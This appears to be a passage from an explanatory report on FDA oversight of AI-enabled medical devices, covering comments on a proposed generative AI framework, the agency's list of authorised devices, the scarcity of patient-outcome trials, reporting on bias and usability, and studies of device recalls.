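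When a device maker does not know what data a foundation model was trained on, FDA suggests that the model's developer voluntarily submit a confidential file that device makers could refer to. According to Innolitics, FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

RAPS's *GenAI* reported that the paper drew more than 500 comments, over ten times as many as the lifecycle draft. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supported the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wanted clear criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. It feared that the grid would in practice become a new classification system, under which similar products would be regulated very differently. It also objected to treating software for patients as riskier simply because patients use it.

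The Chamber preferred tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency", a term that might suggest software has human-like ability. The practical difference may be small, because FDA would choose the benchmark elements to suit each product's intended use and risk. The request for clearer criteria is stronger, because two reviewers could reasonably disagree about when software in a conversation moves from giving information to giving direction.

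Some physicians have favoured larger changes. FDA cites a framework for licensing clinical AI that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in *JAMA* in 2026. According to RAPS, in an earlier round of comments in January 2025, the American College of Radiology wanted updated review pathways for generative AI, while AdvaMed considered FDA's existing powers sufficient.

Lawyers and regulatory specialists have raised different problems. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported doubts about FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. State boards license US doctors, while FDA regulates products. Lenz thought the proposals for review before sale fitted existing processes, and that benchmarking and clinical confirmation were essentially verification and validation under new names. The more basic gap she found was that FDA did not discuss how a manufacturer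 should define the design requirements from which it derives its pass marks.

The most disputed idea is to accept more uncertainty about a device before it is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The American College of Radiology suggested a similar trade-off in its comments on the lifecycle draft. Innolitics, which had lobbied for it, argues that monitoring finds failures that no earlier study could predict and costs companies less before they have any revenue. Lenz noted that FDA has allowed for such trade-offs in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make them. Lenz also thought the monitoring proposals might require new powers.

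FDA made a limited exchange of this kind for ProScan, where special controls gave it a legal basis to require the later study. Doing the same would be harder for a generative product that enters the market through 510(k) under a classification with no monitoring control. A supplier can also change the underlying model after sale. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect such changes. FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027.

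## What does the public record show about authorised devices?

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices authorised for sale in the United States. The list had 343 entries in September 2021 and about 1,614 in September 2026. Researchers who reviewed it found very few trials testing whether the devices improve patients' health. They also found little published information on how devices perform in different groups of patients, though more than before 2021. Most of this research relies on short public summaries, so it is better evidence of what companies disclose than of how they work.

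### The list

According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency finds devices for this list mainly by searching the public summaries of authorised devices for AI-related terms and by checking how it has classified each device. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* reports that some product codes, the short labels FDA gives to types of device, are specific to AI. Each entry names the device and its maker, gives the date of the decision and links to FDA's database, which holds any published summary.

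The agency warns that the list is not comprehensive. It may omit a device that has an ordinary classification and a summary that never mentions AI. Products exempt from review have no authorisation document to search. Newer devices have to wait for the next update, and the July 2025 update was the first since September 2024 (Lenz, 2025, *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*).

FDA also keeps adding devices that it authorised in earlier years, so early counts are too low. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports 168 devices for 2024, but the current list has 235 for that year. Each entry is an authorisation rather than a product, so a scanner that FDA has cleared in three successive versions can appear three times.

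FDA last updated its list on 4 September 2026, according to its *CDRH New* (2026), which gives dates but no totals. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counted 1,614 entries in that version, with decisions up to 29 June. The yearly figures in The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* add up to 1,616. IntuitionLabs and The Medical Futurist both give 114 authorisations for 2020 and 335 for 2025.

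About 76% of the entries are in radiology. The 510(k) pathway accounted for 96.7% of devices authorised up to July 2023 and 94.6% of those that Almarie and colleagues counted for 2024. In about a third of those 2024 clearances, the earlier product used for comparison did not use machine learning.

FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models, and it encourages companies to mention such models in their summaries. A tag would settle some basic questions, such as whether any device on FDA's list uses generative AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) counted two generative AI devices among the 691 on the list in 2023, but a review of the October 2023 list, which IntuitionLabs quotes, found none.

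### What outsiders can see

A listed device has met the requirements of its route to market. FDA does not make GMLP a condition of listing, and the oldest entries date from 1995, 26 years before the principles existed. An outsider who wants to know whether a company followed the principles has to look for signs of them in the published documents.

The public record gives limited information about authorised devices. The 1,227 summaries analysed in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* averaged 11.3 pages, and the shortest was three pages long. FDA's reviewers see the full submission, but the agency cautions that the summaries leave out most of what a company may submit.

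Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, distinguish between what a manufacturer submits, what FDA evaluates and what the public can read. They argue that a summary without subgroup results does not establish that nobody examined subgroups. The documents also differ by regulatory route. A 510(k) summary typically covers the device, its performance tests and the case for equivalence, while FDA prepares a much fuller account of the evidence for a PMA.

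This is a good defence against the charge that companies ignore GMLP, but it does not help people who buy and use the devices. Suppose the company with the head-scan software gave FDA its results for each make of scanner but published only the overall sensitivity of 92%. A hospital with make B scanners could not tell from the summary whether the company had checked each make. The user instructions might supply the missing information, but Lin and colleagues looked at those too and found nothing relevant to their analysis.

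### Trials of patient outcomes

In the largest of these studies, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (*PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues examined every AI-enabled device that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They collected trial numbers from FDA's 510(k) summary pages, read the entries in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and searched the medical database PubMed for publications.

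The paper linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. It calls these trials prospective, meaning that researchers collect the data after the study begins, but its own breakdown classes four of them as retrospective. Twelve had posted results. Of all 34, only three had a main endpoint that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life, while 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute and three measured effects on workflow.

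Of the 34 trials, 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer. Nine reported any results by subgroup, only three of them by race or ethnicity. There were three trials for the 1,059 radiology devices and 12 for the 126 cardiology devices.

These figures do not show the share of devices with any clinical evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found peer-reviewed publications for only 12 devices (0.9%), whereas Lin and colleagues found them for 272 of 691 (39.4%), largely because the two teams used different methods. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted publications from the registered trials, while Lin and colleagues searched for any research on each device by product and manufacturer name. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically look for unregistered studies and may have missed trials where FDA's summary pages were inaccessible.

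The 510(k) pathway does not ordinarily require outcome trials, and neither does GMLP, whose eighth principle is that devices should be tested under clinically relevant conditions. So the study does not show that companies broke a rule or neglected the principles. It also had no comparison group of devices without AI, which might have done no better.

The public record shows how little anyone outside the companies can know about whether authorised devices benefit patients. How much that matters depends on the device. For software that sharpens an image, a trial large enough to detect an effect on deaths would be disproportionate, and a test of image quality provides most of the evidence needed. The case for outcome trials is stronger where software steers treatment, or where it finds more disease and no one knows whether finding it helps patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose outcome trials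 with at least 2,000 patients after clearance, and they do not exempt simpler tools.

### Reporting before and after 2021

Lin and colleagues reviewed the decision summaries of the 691 devices authorised between 1995 and July 2023. Fewer than half of the summaries gave a sample size, 18% gave the number of study sites and 4.5% described the participants' demographics. They also compared devices from before 2021 with later ones.

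| Publicly reported | Before 2021 (437 devices) | 2021 to July 2023 (254 devices) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of demographic bias | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Test or validation data online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| Whether data collection was prospective or retrospective | 39.4% | 52.4% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| Related peer-reviewed research | 43.7% | 31.9% |

The rise in bias assessments is consistent with GMLP having had an effect, but four in five of the newer devices still had no published assessment. Across both periods, only 60 devices had one. Results were compared by sex for 49 of these devices and by age for 37, but by race or ethnicity for only 17 and by skin tone for one.

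The comparison cannot show that GMLP caused the improvement. It splits devices at the start of 2021, but FDA did not publish the principles until late October, so the "after" group includes many devices that had already been authorised by then and others that were well into development. Over the same years, the mix of products changed, and concern about bias in medical AI grew for reasons that had little to do with FDA. If GMLP caused the gains, it is also unclear why the reporting of safety assessments fell by more than half. The drop in published research may be less worrying, because there had been less time to publish papers on the newer devices.

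A later audit covers years in which GMLP had more time to take effect. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for terms such as "bias" and "usability", then read the relevant passages. They scored 519 summaries against six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy medical AI.

The share of scored summaries with evidence on fairness, mostly performance by subgroup, rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. The share with evidence on usability, including how people work with the software, fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. Reporting therefore improved on GMLP's third principle, about representative patients, and worsened on its seventh, about how the human and the AI perform together. The share of summaries with evidence on at least three of the six FUTURE-AI principles did not change significantly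 over the period.

The percentages probably make the companies' reporting look better than it is, because Salih and colleagues excluded 586 summaries in which they found no relevant evidence. The 130 summaries with evidence on fairness make up 25% of the 519 they scored, but only 12% of the 1,105 they began with.

The audit is also stricter than GMLP in scoring explainability. Only 3.5% of the scored summaries had evidence of it, such as a heat map of the image regions that influenced the result. GMLP's principles cover clear information and how well people can interpret the output, but they do not recommend any such technique. FDA warns in its lifecycle draft that a poor visual explanation can mislead. Salih and colleagues caution that missing evidence does not prove non-compliance.

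### Recalls

Recall records depend less than summaries on what companies choose to disclose. In the United States, recalls include corrections to devices in use as well as removals. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance.

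They also found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. Part of that gap may exist because many of the products had been on the market for only a few years, so any recall so far had to be early.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices authorised by August 2024, of which 43 had a recall. Its raw figures agree in direction with Lee's, but also show a much larger difference between software sold alone and software built into equipment.

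| Type of device | Devices | With a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

When Ren and colleagues analysed all the factors together, the link between clinical evidence and recalls weakened. Devices with missing study information had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, or no difference. For software combined with hardware, the estimated ratio was 4.45, with an interval from 1.92 to 10.66.

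This matters for Lee's result because the analysis did not adjust for hardware. If makers of scanners and monitors publish fewer clinical studies, and their machines have more parts that can fail, devices without published studies would be recalled more often even if better studies would have prevented none of the recalls. Hardware could also partly explain why Lee found far more recalls among publicly traded companies, some of which are large equipment makers.

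Many recalls also have nothing to do with the AI. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a probe handle that could crack, a faulty locking mechanism and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. One device accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls they examined. Software problems caused three-quarters of the recalls, but these included lost images and machines that were slow to start. Only a few recalls, such as one for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment, resembled the failures that GMLP addresses.

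A clean recall record also does not show that a model works well. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports for 36 of the 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. A cracked handle is easy to notice and report. But if software fails to flag a small bleed and the radiologist misses it too, the patient's later decline may look like the course of the illness, and nobody has a reason to report the device.
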